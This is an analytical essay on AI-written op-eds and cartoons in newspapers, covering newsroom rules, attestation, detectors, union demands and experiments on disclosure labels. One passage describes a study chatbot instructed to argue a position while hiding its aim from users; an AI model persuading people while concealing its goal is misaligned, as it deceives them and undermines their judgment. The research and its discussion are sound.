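Bad drawing is a problem that better image generators will probably solve. The objection in Rogers, in *Open Letter on AI use in editorial cartooning*, written for the foundation named after the Washington Post cartoonist Herb Block, would survive that. Block thought cartooning was suited to "scoffing at the high and the mighty," and Rogers fears that the press is losing this to AI. An image generator can scoff at anyone its user names. What disappears is a particular employee with a reputation and a grudge, who might draw something the owner would rather not see. (Whether the Sun's staff would use the tool that way is another matter, and five cartoons are too few to tell.)

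In *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*, written for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, the cartoonist Rob Tornoe (2026) treats such cartoons and AI-generated columns as one problem. He argues that editors who let writers use chatbots are "also outsourcing the thinking and creativity they sought in the first place." That criticism fits a guest columnist better than it fits the Sun, because the Sun's editors had presumably thought about the mayor before they asked for a picture.

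On September 25, the Hamilton County Reporter, a smaller paper, printed a guest column in favor of capitalism with an AI-generated cartoon, apparently supplied by the columnist. The paper's own cartoonist, Tim Campbell, found the cartoon on page 10 while looking for ideas. In *Resident Human Being vs AI Slop*, Campbell (2026) recalls texting the publisher that a man who wanted to promote capitalism "should be willing to hire someone to create an image."

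By November, a publishing trade site had posted an AI-written article about the Baltimore Sun's AI cartoons and what they mean for the industry, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Discusses Baltimore Sun’s AI Cartoons* (2026). The article cited Kallaugher and the cartoonists' association.

### Labels, readers and owners of the view

| Case | Were readers told? | Did a person read or see it before publication? | Did anyone endorse the view? |
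|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian's GPT-3 essay, 2020 | Yes, in the headline and a detailed note | Yes, editors assembled it from eight drafts | No, although the editors had chosen the thesis |
| Los Angeles Times, Insights, from 2025 | Yes, with a disclaimer | No | No, the paper disclaimed any judgment |
| Il Foglio AI, from 2025 | Yes, in the name of the supplement | Yes, journalists read the answers | Not clearly, since the paper presented it as an experiment |
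| Baltimore Sun cartoons, 2026 | Yes, in a note with the cartoon | Yes, by the paper's account of how staff made it | In effect the editorial staff, but no named person |

All four publishers disclosed the machine's role to readers, so disclosure can't explain why one of these projects went wrong within a day. (Whether readers take in such labels, and how the labels affect their trust, is a separate question.) Insights was the only project whose output no person read before publication (second column), and the only one from which the publisher had to withdraw text in a hurry. With four cases this could be a coincidence, but the connection is easy to see, because almost anyone on the staff would have stopped at the words "1920s Klan."

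The Guardian's editors read every line of the essay but would not have vouched for any of them. That hardly matters for a one-off demonstration, but it matters more on an editorial page, where someone should be able to defend a cartoon of the mayor if he objects to it.

The Los Angeles Times told readers that its editorial staff had not created the analysis, while the Baltimore Sun said its editorial staff had produced the cartoon. The Sun's cartoons may well be worse than most of the notes in Insights, but a reader angry about one knows which office to write to, whereas the Los Angeles Times gives readers a feedback form.

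## What do newsroom rules say, and are they enforced?

In 2025 the Los Angeles Times began putting machine-written counterarguments below its own columnists' work. It does not accept machine-written text from outside contributors, who may use AI only for research and reporting. The paper explained this to Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business. After The Wall Street Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed in August 2026, Benton asked opinion editors at 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would do the same.

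None of the editors who replied would publish an AI-written op-ed, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The article doesn't give the number of replies. It names six papers, including the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, which no longer runs an opinion section.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many editors replied. Suppose a quarter of opinion editors would accept a machine-written op-ed. If only five replied, there would be nearly a one in four chance that all of them would say no (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). If all 24 replied, the chance would be about one in a thousand. The editors who replied also weren't a random sample. Anyone who quietly accepts such pieces had little reason to admit it that week, so the inquiry is better evidence of what editors will defend in public than of what they print.

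### What the rules regulate

The simplest rules ban the use of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer refuses poetry, petitions, press releases and anything "written by or with the assistance of" AI programs. Chris Jones, who edits the Chicago Tribune's editorial page, told Benton he wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans. Period."

Christianity Today (2026) published its policy after a New York Times contributor admitted using at least five AI programs on an essay, though she said she had not pasted in their text. One program helped her stay on topic within a paragraph. Christianity Today's editors noted that people increasingly accept this kind of help, but said that they themselves do not.

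The New York Times has the most detailed ban, a policy for freelancers that covers both the newsroom and the opinion section. In May 2026 the standards editor, Susan Wessling, emailed all of the paper's freelancers a reminder of the policy, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The ban extends to any material "that has been input into these tools," so pasting a draft into a chatbot breaks the rule even if the writer ignores the answer. Wessling also told freelancers not to enter other copyrighted material, so this part of the rule is probably meant to protect copyright as much as prose.

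Times freelancers may still use AI for "high-level brainstorming," provided they don't enter any of their material. With written approval, they may also use AI tools to report on the tools themselves. The banned products include AI-powered search such as Google's AI Overviews, according to Dupré in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. That may surprise contributors, because even a Google search for a date can return an AI-written answer above the results.

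Wessling wrote that the Times expects outsiders to meet the same standards as staff "as far as possible," because readers don't distinguish between them. But the paper told Dupré that its own journalists have separate AI guidelines and approved AI tools. When a staff reporter used an AI summary as a quotation, the Times faulted the reporter in its correction for not checking the tool's output, whereas a freelancer would have been at fault for using the tool at all.

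Other papers limit how much AI can do. USA Today allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. The Los Angeles Times also lets contributors research an article with a chatbot, as long as they write the text themselves. Helen Jung of The Oregonian would go further and let contributors polish their work with AI, but not use it to generate the argument or the draft. She thought it would be hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from doing this when news organizations already run op-eds that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials.

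Scientific American's *Submission Instructions* address Jung's comparison by prohibiting ghostwritten opinion pieces, whoever the ghostwriter is. The editors expect to work directly with the writer. Few newspapers could adopt this rule, because they would lose most of their opinion pieces from senators.

A third approach is to require contributors to tell the editor about their use of AI. Education Week permits generative AI only if the writer discloses it beforehand. The Washington Post requires contributors to attest to the editor that they did not use AI. Exceptions to the Financial Times's ban need approval, so someone has to ask for them.

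Rules about disclosing AI use to readers are rarer, and they mostly come from outlets that let AI do the drafting. The best-known American example, which concerns news, is Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that their editor, Chris Quinn, advertised in October 2025 for an "AI rewrite specialist" who would use a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-check them. These articles carry the reporter's name with the words "Advance Local Express Desk." A note at the bottom, quoted in SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*, says that staff reviewed the article and that AI tools assisted in producing it, which understates the chatbot's role in writing the first draft.

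The Media Copilot, a trade site about AI in the media, also permits AI drafting and used it for its article on Benton's inquiry. The byline is "The Copilot," a generative AI writer, and Romy Abu-Fadel is named as the editor. According to a note, AI drafts such posts and human editors then edit them carefully. Near the end, the article quotes someone called Fleischer, whom it has not introduced, on readers paying for "the words and thoughts of human beings." Human writers also make that mistake, but the editing was supposed to catch it.

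### Three standards at the Journal

The Wall Street Journal has different rules for different people. Its newsroom uses generative AI to summarize and translate articles and to help with data-driven investigations. According to the web page that Nover quotes, a journalist must review any work with "AI inputs" before publication.

Paul Gigot bars his opinion staff, but not guest writers, from drafting with AI. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reprints one of his reasons, that young writers need to learn to write for themselves "or they should leave the business."

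The Journal is strictest with its professional writers, while the Times seems to be strictest with its guests. Both choices make some sense, because the Journal pays its columnists to write, and the Times can supervise a reporter who uses an approved tool but not a freelancer working at home.

But the Journal's rules leave a gap for guest columns. In the newsroom, a journalist must review AI-assisted work. An op-ed editor presumably reads every guest column too, but Gigot's test does not require the editor to know that AI was involved. Guest columnists, who have the least training in checking a model's output, can therefore use it without telling anyone.

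### Does accountability require writing every word?

Most publications that ban AI-generated prose don't argue for the ban, but the magazine *The American Conservative* does. *The American Conservative's AI Writing Policy* (Mills and Russo, 2026) starts from a line in a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable." Mills and Russo reason that journalism is trustworthy only if particular people are responsible for getting it right and stand to lose something if they don't. They conclude that a journalist can be responsible for a whole article only by writing all of it. The magazine therefore refuses AI-generated prose, although Mills and Russo welcome AI for research and data processing.

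The last step goes too far, because editorial boards and people who sign ghostwritten op-eds already answer for words somebody else wrote, and someone who signs a machine's draft can accept the same responsibility for it.

Mills and Russo argue more convincingly in the same piece that writing is how a journalist finds out whether an article is true. They point to reporters who looked up routine background, or a fact for the closing line, and found something that changed the whole story. A person reading a finished draft has much less reason to look. This supports a ban on machine drafting even if the signatory sincerely accepts responsibility, because nobody would have tested the article in that way. It is a weaker reason to ban light editing, which happens after the journalist has written the article.

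### Telling contributors

A rule can't affect a writer who hasn't heard of it. Crikey removed four articles by a contributor to whom it had never sent its guidelines. The New York Times did better, emailing every freelancer in its database a link to the full policy. But many guest essayists write for the paper only once, and those who had never written for it before were unlikely to be in the database. In July 2026, the paper's public instructions for guest essays covered originality, conflicts of interest and fact-checking but not AI. Editors may well tell contributors about the ban after accepting an essay, but a writer who has already used AI then has to decide whether to confess.

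The Post now requires contributors to confirm that no AI or editing software manipulated their submissions. Yet in 2025 it was planning to let amateurs submit opinion columns with the help of an AI writing coach called Ember, according to GovTech's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns*. Ember was to have a tracker showing the strength of the piece, a sidebar with entries such as "early thesis" and "memorable ending," and an assistant that asked "developmental questions." A columnist who had used it would have found it awkward to give the confirmation the Post now requires.

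### Attestation

An attestation is useful mainly because contributors who could otherwise have stayed silent must make a false statement to hide the truth, which gives the editor a clear reason to act if this comes out later. It also makes honest contributors think before they submit, but it cannot stop anyone from lying.

The Post's version loses some of this because its wording is too broad. Most people who have used a spelling checker will sign it anyway, reasonably assuming that the paper doesn't mean spelling, and some will assume the same about a chatbot that tidied their paragraphs. If the writers of all 17 Post columns flagged in Semafor's count gave the required confirmation, either the detector was wrong about all 17 or at least one confirmation was untrue as the Post worded it.

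Editors would probably get better answers by asking a narrower question, such as whether AI wrote, rewrote or shortened any sentence in the piece, and if so, which. This would cover the use readers are most likely to object to, without requiring writers to disclose a spelling checker. It would still depend on writers' honesty, which a total ban discourages.

### Screening with detectors

Megan Schrader, who edits the Denver Post's editorial pages, screens letters and columns with Grammarly's AI detector. She told Benton she was certain the paper had unknowingly published AI-written material anyway. Jung has run submissions at The Oregonian through detectors and doesn't find them especially reliable.

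The American Conservative checks every submission with what Mills and Russo call the best available tools and the editors' judgment, and rejects anything the editors "believe to be generated by AI." Belief is a low standard of proof, but it is easier to defend before publication, when a rejected writer faces no public accusation and can send the article elsewhere. Retracting a published article on the same evidence could damage the writer's career.

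A drawback of private rejection is that nobody can count the mistakes. Opinion desks seldom explain their rejections. The Times tells writers to assume a piece has been rejected if they have heard nothing in three business days. A writer whose natural style sets off a detector could be rejected for years without learning why, and the editors would never learn that they had been wrong.

### An editor's judgment

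The Post-Gazette's opinion team had two people. Brandon McGinley, its former editorial page editor, told Benton that they relied on "gut" when they suspected AI. He said they might need a different approach today because AI writing has become more common and harder to spot.

Editors who rely on instinct will mostly catch careless users, because instinct works best on bad machine prose. If a contributor denies using AI, the editor has no evidence to show them, only an opinion about their sentences.

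Fact-checking gives editors firmer evidence. The Times asks guest essayists for an annotated copy that lists a source for each factual assertion, and its checkers prefer primary sources, such as a research paper rather than a news report about it. A writer will struggle to find a source for a statistic that a model invented. But a machine-written essay with accurate facts would pass, because the checkers test only the facts. Fact-checking also takes staff time, which a two-person team may not have.

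### The sanction

News organizations can penalize a writer by adding a note to the piece, removing it or ending the relationship. The Times warns guest writers that it considers past errors when deciding whether to accept their future work, and it has dropped a freelance reviewer over AI-assisted plagiarism. Staff have more at stake because they can lose their jobs. Dupré reports that Ars Technica, a technology site, fired a writer over an AI-fabricated quotation.

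A ban from a newspaper hurts a freelancer who needs the fee, but it matters much less to a senator or a chief executive who publishes one op-ed a year and has other ways to be heard. Education Week doesn't usually pay for opinion essays, so it can't withhold payment either. The contributors who can most easily have a person or a machine write for them also have the least to lose from a ban, so only a public penalty is effective against them.

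Newspapers also break their own rules, and there may be nobody to penalize them. McClatchy, a newspaper chain, has an AI system that produces new versions of reporters' articles, which the reporters must check. CJR describes one version published with an error the reporters had missed. Somebody later deleted the line without publishing a correction, in apparent violation of company policy. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, said its journalists had reviewed the article before publication and confirmed it was factual.

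### What unions are asking for

Journalists' unions want AI rules in their contracts for this reason. On April 7, 2026, leaders of the New York Times editorial union wrote to the publisher that the paper's AI standards were too vague and had caused editorial problems, according to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026). The book reviewer's plagiarism had pushed them to demand clearer standards in their contract talks.

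Jim Luttrell, who chairs the union's unit at the Times, told Semafor that the current policies are "meaningless" because management can change or violate them as it likes. He cited a plan to test AI summaries in the paper's search tool, which the union considers a breach of the Times's standards. A contract is harder to ignore because management can't rewrite it alone and the union can usually take a breach to an outside arbitrator.

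The union has proposed requiring human oversight for any use of AI. It also wants staff to share 22.5% of the money from licensing the paper's work for AI training. The union at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, went further in March 2026 and authorized the first US newsroom strike over AI protections (Nieman Lab, *The Weekly Wrap*, 2026).

Union contracts would do little about op-eds by outside writers such as Druckenmiller, because they cover only the publisher's employees. But an oversight clause could make a real difference to opinion tools that publishers run themselves. If the Los Angeles Times had been bound by such a clause in 2025, someone would have had to read the note about the Klan before it was published under Gustavo Arellano's column.

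### Cutting 1,500 words to 800

Suppose an economist writes 1,500 words on tariffs without any help. The paper wants 800. The economist pastes the draft into a chatbot, asks for a version at that length, reads the result, approves it and sends it in. The Financial Times faced something close to this with Ricardo Hausmann's column. Here is how the rules would apply to the economist:

| Outlet | What the rule turns on | Is the short version acceptable? |
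|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Any AI writing without approval | No, unless an editor approved it first |
| New York Times | Any AI editing, or entering a draft | No, and cutting by hand afterwards would not help |
| Washington Post | The writer's attestation | No, the economist could not truthfully sign |
| USA Today | Anything beyond spelling and grammar | No |
| Chicago Tribune | Humans must craft and hone the piece | No, since cutting is honing |
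| Philadelphia Inquirer | Any AI assistance | No |
| Los Angeles Times | Generated text | Unclear |
| The American Conservative | AI-generated prose | Unclear |
| Education Week | Telling the editors beforehand | Possibly, if the economist asks first |
| Wall Street Journal, guests | Whose argument it is | Yes |

The two unclear cases depend on what the chatbot did. If it only deleted sentences, every remaining word is the economist's, and it would be odd to call the text generated. But chatbots usually rewrite as they shorten, so many of the sentences are new. The economist may need to compare the two versions line by line to know which happened.

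That comparison matters more than who typed what. Say the draft claimed that tariffs would raise prices "unless the dollar strengthens enough to offset them." A model shortening the draft may well drop the condition, leaving the economist with a prediction they don't believe. A tired human editor could make the same cut, but would normally send the edited version back for approval, and the economist would check it for changes in meaning. People may read a chatbot's version of their own article less suspiciously because they asked for it.

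A detector wouldn't help an editor distinguish a condensed draft from an article that a model wrote from a few notes, because the two could easily get the same score. The economist's original 1,500-word draft would be more useful. An editor who has both versions can see what the model changed and restore anything important. A dishonest writer could have a model write the long draft too, but couldn't then blame the false attestation on its wording. Of these rules, Education Week's is the most likely to get the original draft to an editor, because the economist loses nothing by mentioning it.

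The papers with total bans could also cut long submissions themselves, but their instructions currently discourage this. The Inquirer asks for a complete draft of about 700 words, with "a little wiggle room," and the Times usually wants 800 to 1,200. A first-time contributor with 1,500 words on tariffs may have to cut as much as half, which a chatbot can do in ten seconds, before an editor will read the piece.

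## Do disclosure labels work?

A newspaper that prints the economist's shortened column on tariffs could add a disclosure label, a notice that AI helped produce the text. People want such labels to serve different purposes. A label might only inform readers, or it might also lead them to discount the argument. It might discourage writers from submitting machine-written opinion. Many editors also hope that being open about AI will protect readers' trust in the paper.

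A disclosure label can serve one purpose and fail at another. Researchers have mostly tested labels on news stories, headlines and unsigned messages, so some of their results may not apply to signed op-eds.

### What readers learn from a label

Readers can't reliably spot machine-written arguments on their own. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed Americans short policy arguments written by a language model. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. When a label named an AI model as the author, 94.6% believed it.

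Those people were taking a survey and had little else to look at. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put a label at the top of news articles and told participants to read it first, an instruction that readers of a real opinion page don't get. Six of the 40 participants still said later that they had missed or skipped the label in at least one session.

Readers who don't know that a writer used AI can also misjudge the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Each writer then received an AI-written version to edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme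 and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales, and much better educated.

Readers of an unlabeled op-ed may therefore think the signatory is surer of the argument than the signatory's own draft would have suggested. Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether a label corrects this impression. If a label disclosed only that AI was used, readers wouldn't know whether the signatory was more or less sure than the op-ed suggests.

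A short label can also mislead. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments in 2023 and 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Though older, the study is still the clearest test of what readers take "AI-generated" to mean. In the first experiment, that label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings as much for true headlines as for false ones, and as much for headlines by human journalists as for those by ChatGPT.

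In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. The label had no significant effect when they told participants that AI had only improved the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they told participants that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Ratings fell by about the same amount when participants got no explanation, apparently because people assumed full automation.

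Most opinion pieces that Pangram flags appear to be only partly machine-written, so a bare "AI-generated" label would mislead readers about most of them.

### Do readers discount the argument?

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether people are less persuaded by an argument when they know that a machine wrote it. Each of the 1,601 participants read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had generated the messages with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

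Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore plausibly have removed at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the effect. However, older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human label.

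The label probably mattered less for these messages than it would for op-eds. They had no named author and relied on evidence, which can persuade people regardless of who supplies it. The label also called the model an expert. Op-eds often depend on the writer's own experience. The narrator of the Mississippi column, for example, had to make two daughters wait for ice cream, and an honest label would have undermined most of that column. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to carry a larger penalty if AI imitates personal appeals.

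Two years later, a test with a newer model gave the same result for a label alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Support for that position rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

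At least 98% of every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the bare label gave them no new information. That can't explain the earlier result, though, because most people who saw an unlabeled message in 2024 did not think AI had written it.

Readers already know that an op-ed is trying to persuade them, so disclosing the purpose of a machine-written one may not help much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research showing that disclosing intent adds little when the intent is obvious. Some of the drop in their experiment may also have come from people learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal. However, op-ed readers don't know what prompt the signatory typed. They might think harder about an article if a note explained that it began as a request for 700 words against the Treasury's bond purchases, but nobody seems to have tried this.

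Labels may have more effect on how carefully people judge an argument's logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate how logical 32 reader comments on news articles were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. People had written all of them with AI assistance, but each participant saw every comment under one of four labels or with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. The flawed ones did not:

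| Label | Average rating of flawed comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The human label made people less critical than they were with no label, while the AI label didn't make them more critical. A byline is in effect a human label, so if an editor added "written by AI" to a signed op-ed, readers might notice bad reasoning they would otherwise have let pass.

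Most contributors would prefer the label "with AI assistance," and participants who saw it were as lenient as if no AI had been involved. They took it to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, whereas they took "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined AI's ideas. A contributor who had gone back and forth with a chatbot could defend either label, but would have an obvious reason to choose "with AI assistance."

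The low rating for unlabeled comments is hard to explain, since people usually assume a person wrote an unlabeled text. The participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, which few people do before reading opinion articles. So the experiment shows that labels can affect how people judge reasoning when they are looking for mistakes, but it may exaggerate the effect on ordinary readers.

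Labels on some articles could also make readers too trusting of the rest. Altay and Gilardi looked for this and found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. If the same happens with text, labeling would mainly benefit contributors who don't disclose their use of AI.

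### Trust in the newspaper

The best-known experiment on trust was published in 2024. For *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans to read one of three news stories produced by an AI company's software. The stories covered the *Barbie* film, a summit of world leaders and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some participants saw a label explaining that the news organization, which was fictional, had used AI to generate the story.

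Readers who saw the label rated the organization's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who didn't, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The label hardly changed ratings of the story's accuracy and fairness.

The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who already distrusted the news didn't react. This is unfortunate for newspapers, because the readers who mind most are probably the ones most likely to subscribe.

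Opinion readers might react more strongly to disclosure, because they expect an opinion to belong to somebody. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant lowered their rating of a persuasive text after learning that 20% of it came from AI. They had thought it was well written, but now felt it "lacked a soul." This is only one person's comment, but readers are unlikely to make the same complaint about a weather report.

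Political campaigning is closer to opinion than news is. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain a description of planned campaign outreach on an important issue. People in both countries found the outreach less acceptable and trusted the organization behind it less if a chatbot, rather than a human campaigner, would do the talking. But they judged the outreach from a description, without having the conversation.

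Individuals who disclose AI use lose trust too. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments on people such as professors, analysts and supervisors, and on organizations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. None of these roles quite matches an op-ed writer's, but a professor who signs a guest column asks readers for much the same kind of trust.

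### Why silence can pay

Readers still want news organizations to disclose AI use. In Toff and Simon's survey, 81% of the people who had seen no label supported disclosure, as did 84% of those who had just seen one. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes that readers ask about a text's origin even where EU law exempts the publisher from disclosing it because a human has reviewed the text.

Readers ask for disclosure labels, but they may trust a newspaper less for adding one and still find the argument just as persuasive. An editor who omits the label avoids this loss of trust unless someone finds out that a machine wrote the piece.

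Suppose two newspapers each start with a trust rating of 5.9, and each publishes an op-ed that a chatbot drafted. The honest one adds a label and falls to 5.5, a certain loss of 0.4 points. The silent one loses nothing unless it is caught. If *q* is the chance of that and *L* is the number of points it would then lose, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. Silence is the better bet whenever

*q* × *L* < 0.4.

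In the same thirteen experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. One of the researchers, in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." Nobody has measured how much trust a newspaper loses when it is exposed. If exposure lowers trust by 1.2 points, three times the 0.4 points lost by labeling, a newspaper loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. Even if exposure removed all 5.9 points of trust, silence would still lose less on average when that chance was below 0.4 ÷ 5.9, or about 7%.

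Reporters rarely investigate any particular op-ed, so the chance that a single machine-written article is exposed may well be low. But if that chance is 2%, a paper that publishes 21 of them without labels has about a 35% chance (1 − 0.98²¹) of at least one being exposed. Suppose exposure lowers trust by 1.2 points, and labeling lowers it by 0.4 points only once, because readers then know that the paper uses AI. Labeling then becomes the better policy at about 21 articles. A paper that runs one machine-drafted column a year has less reason to disclose it. Nobody has tested whether the loss of trust from labeling stops after the first label. If every new label lowers trust further, staying silent could look better even for papers that publish more than 21 such articles.

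A newspaper that prints only human-written op-eds gets no credit for this, because its opinion page looks just like that of a newspaper that prints machine-written op-eds without disclosing them. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) reports that some readers suggested explicit "no AI" labels. But the newspaper that hides its use of AI could print those labels too, and results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that a human label makes people more forgiving of bad arguments.

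Editors are making this choice when trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute's survey began measuring it in 2015, according to the *Digital News Report 2026* (2026), which covers 48 markets. A newspaper with low reader trust may be reluctant to lose even 0.4 points.

### Do labels deter anyone?

If disclosing AI use makes readers trust writers less, a rule requiring disclosure might discourage writers from using AI, or at least from using it carelessly. The experiments on readers can't test this, because the researchers chose the texts and attached the labels themselves.

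In a second experiment with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them about side effects of AI assistance, such as its tendency to make their political opinions seem more extreme. Most writers had said they would dislike that effect, but the warnings did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Writers have more to lose from a public label than from a private warning, so a label could still work better.

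Voluntary labels are likely to be missing from the articles that need them most. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) compared readers' and writers' views on whether different uses of AI should be disclosed. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, but writers saw less. A contributor who accepts the output of a one-line prompt may therefore feel less obliged to disclose it than one who spends hours correcting the AI's work.

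Compulsory labels need enforcement. In an article posted by the University of Arizona, the researchers who ran the thirteen experiments suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply if an organization enforces its policy strictly, with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors are least reliable on partly machine-written text. Writers who would never lie to an editor may well give up AI under such a rule, but others can work out that it is hard to prove AI wrote a draft they have lightly revised.

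### Three ways to word it

The note on the economist's column might take any of these forms:

- "AI was used in the production of this article."
- "The author wrote a draft of 1,500 words, and a chatbot cut it to 800."
- "The author chose this argument, has checked every sentence and will answer for it."

A label that says only that AI was used is the easiest to write, but readers are likely to take it to mean that AI did everything. A label that explains what AI did should prevent that mistake, just as explaining AI's limited role removed the significant drop in headline ratings in Altay and Gilardi's study.

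Gentler wording doesn't always help. In the thirteen trust experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the AI's work. This may be compatible with Altay and Gilardi's result, because they asked whether headlines were accurate and worth sharing, while the trust experiments measured trust in the people and organizations using AI. A reader could accept every figure in the economist's column and still think less of the economist for using AI to shorten it.

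Adding detail to a label may even make things worse. Prajod and colleagues compared one-line labels with paragraph-long ones on political and lifestyle news. For articles with heavy AI use, the short version read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The long version listed the work the AI had done, mentioned that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an email address for reporting errors. The study had 34 participants after the researchers excluded six who had missed a label.

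| | No label | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the paragraph-length label reduced trust in the outlet, and only on lifestyle articles. That is slightly reassuring for opinion pages, whose subjects are closer to politics. The overall difference in subscriptions between the paragraph-length label and no label fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant for heavily AI-written articles. The numbers are tiny, so a larger experiment might well find something different. Everyone also read the unlabeled articles first, so some of the decline could reflect boredom.

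When the researchers showed participants both versions, 22 of the 34 preferred the paragraph, although it had done worse. They liked knowing what the AI had done, and some saw the email address as a step toward accountability. Six predicted that people would skip such long notices, and some compared them to the cookie warnings that people accept without reading. Eight of the 11 who preferred one line suggested a short label that opens to show more. This seems the best design available, though the experiment did not test it. In a later paper, Prajod argues that a long notice can create an illusion of transparency because readers scroll past it.

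A list of sources may do more for trust than a longer description of the AI's role. In Toff and Simon's experiment, AI labels lowered trust, but the drop largely disappeared when the story ended with links to the reports behind it. Opinion desks could add such lists with little extra work where, like the New York Times, they already collect sources from guest essayists. A list would support an economist's figures on tariffs, but it couldn't show that the economist believes the conclusion.

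Only the third wording addresses that, and no experiment has tested it on an op-ed. Prajod and colleagues included human approval in their long label, but with so much other information that its effect can't be isolated. The 11% to 15% of Toff and Simon's participants who felt no need to know how an outlet used AI, "as long as they stand by their reporting," would presumably be satisfied with this wording alone.

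The first sentence would do little good without the second. A contributor can promise to answer for an article without having thought much about it, and readers could not tell. The two sentences total about 30 words. They would also have improved the Financial Times's note on Ricardo Hausmann's column, which left it unclear who had used the AI.

### What readers are owed

Another argument for labels doesn't depend on their effect on trust or persuasion. Readers take a byline to mean that the named person wrote the article. If a model wrote most of it, the newspaper is misinforming them about who wrote it, and should correct that whether or not the correction changes anyone's opinion of the argument.

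Newspapers already accept this reasoning for conflicts of interest. If an economist who owns shares in a steel company writes in favor of steel tariffs, readers are entitled to know about the shares, even if the argument is sound and the disclosure makes some of them less receptive to it. On this view, the loss of trust a label causes is a poor reason to omit it, because the newspaper would be relying on trust that readers might withdraw if they knew the facts.

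Opponents of labels reply that the person speaking in an op-ed is the one who signs it, regardless of who or what chose the words. If an economist worked out the argument and stands by it, the byline is accurate. Paul Gigot made this kind of argument in defending Stanley Druckenmiller. A label could leave readers worse informed, since many would conclude that a machine had also done the thinking. If people trust an outlet less but find its article just as accurate and fair, they may be prejudiced against the tool.

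This reply is a strong argument against bare labels and against labeling every small use of AI. Almost all participants in Prajod and colleagues' study were comfortable with AI helping to edit, and a few doubted that such help needed a label. Altay and Gilardi's participants most strongly favored labeling articles written entirely by AI, but they also favored labels for most lesser uses.

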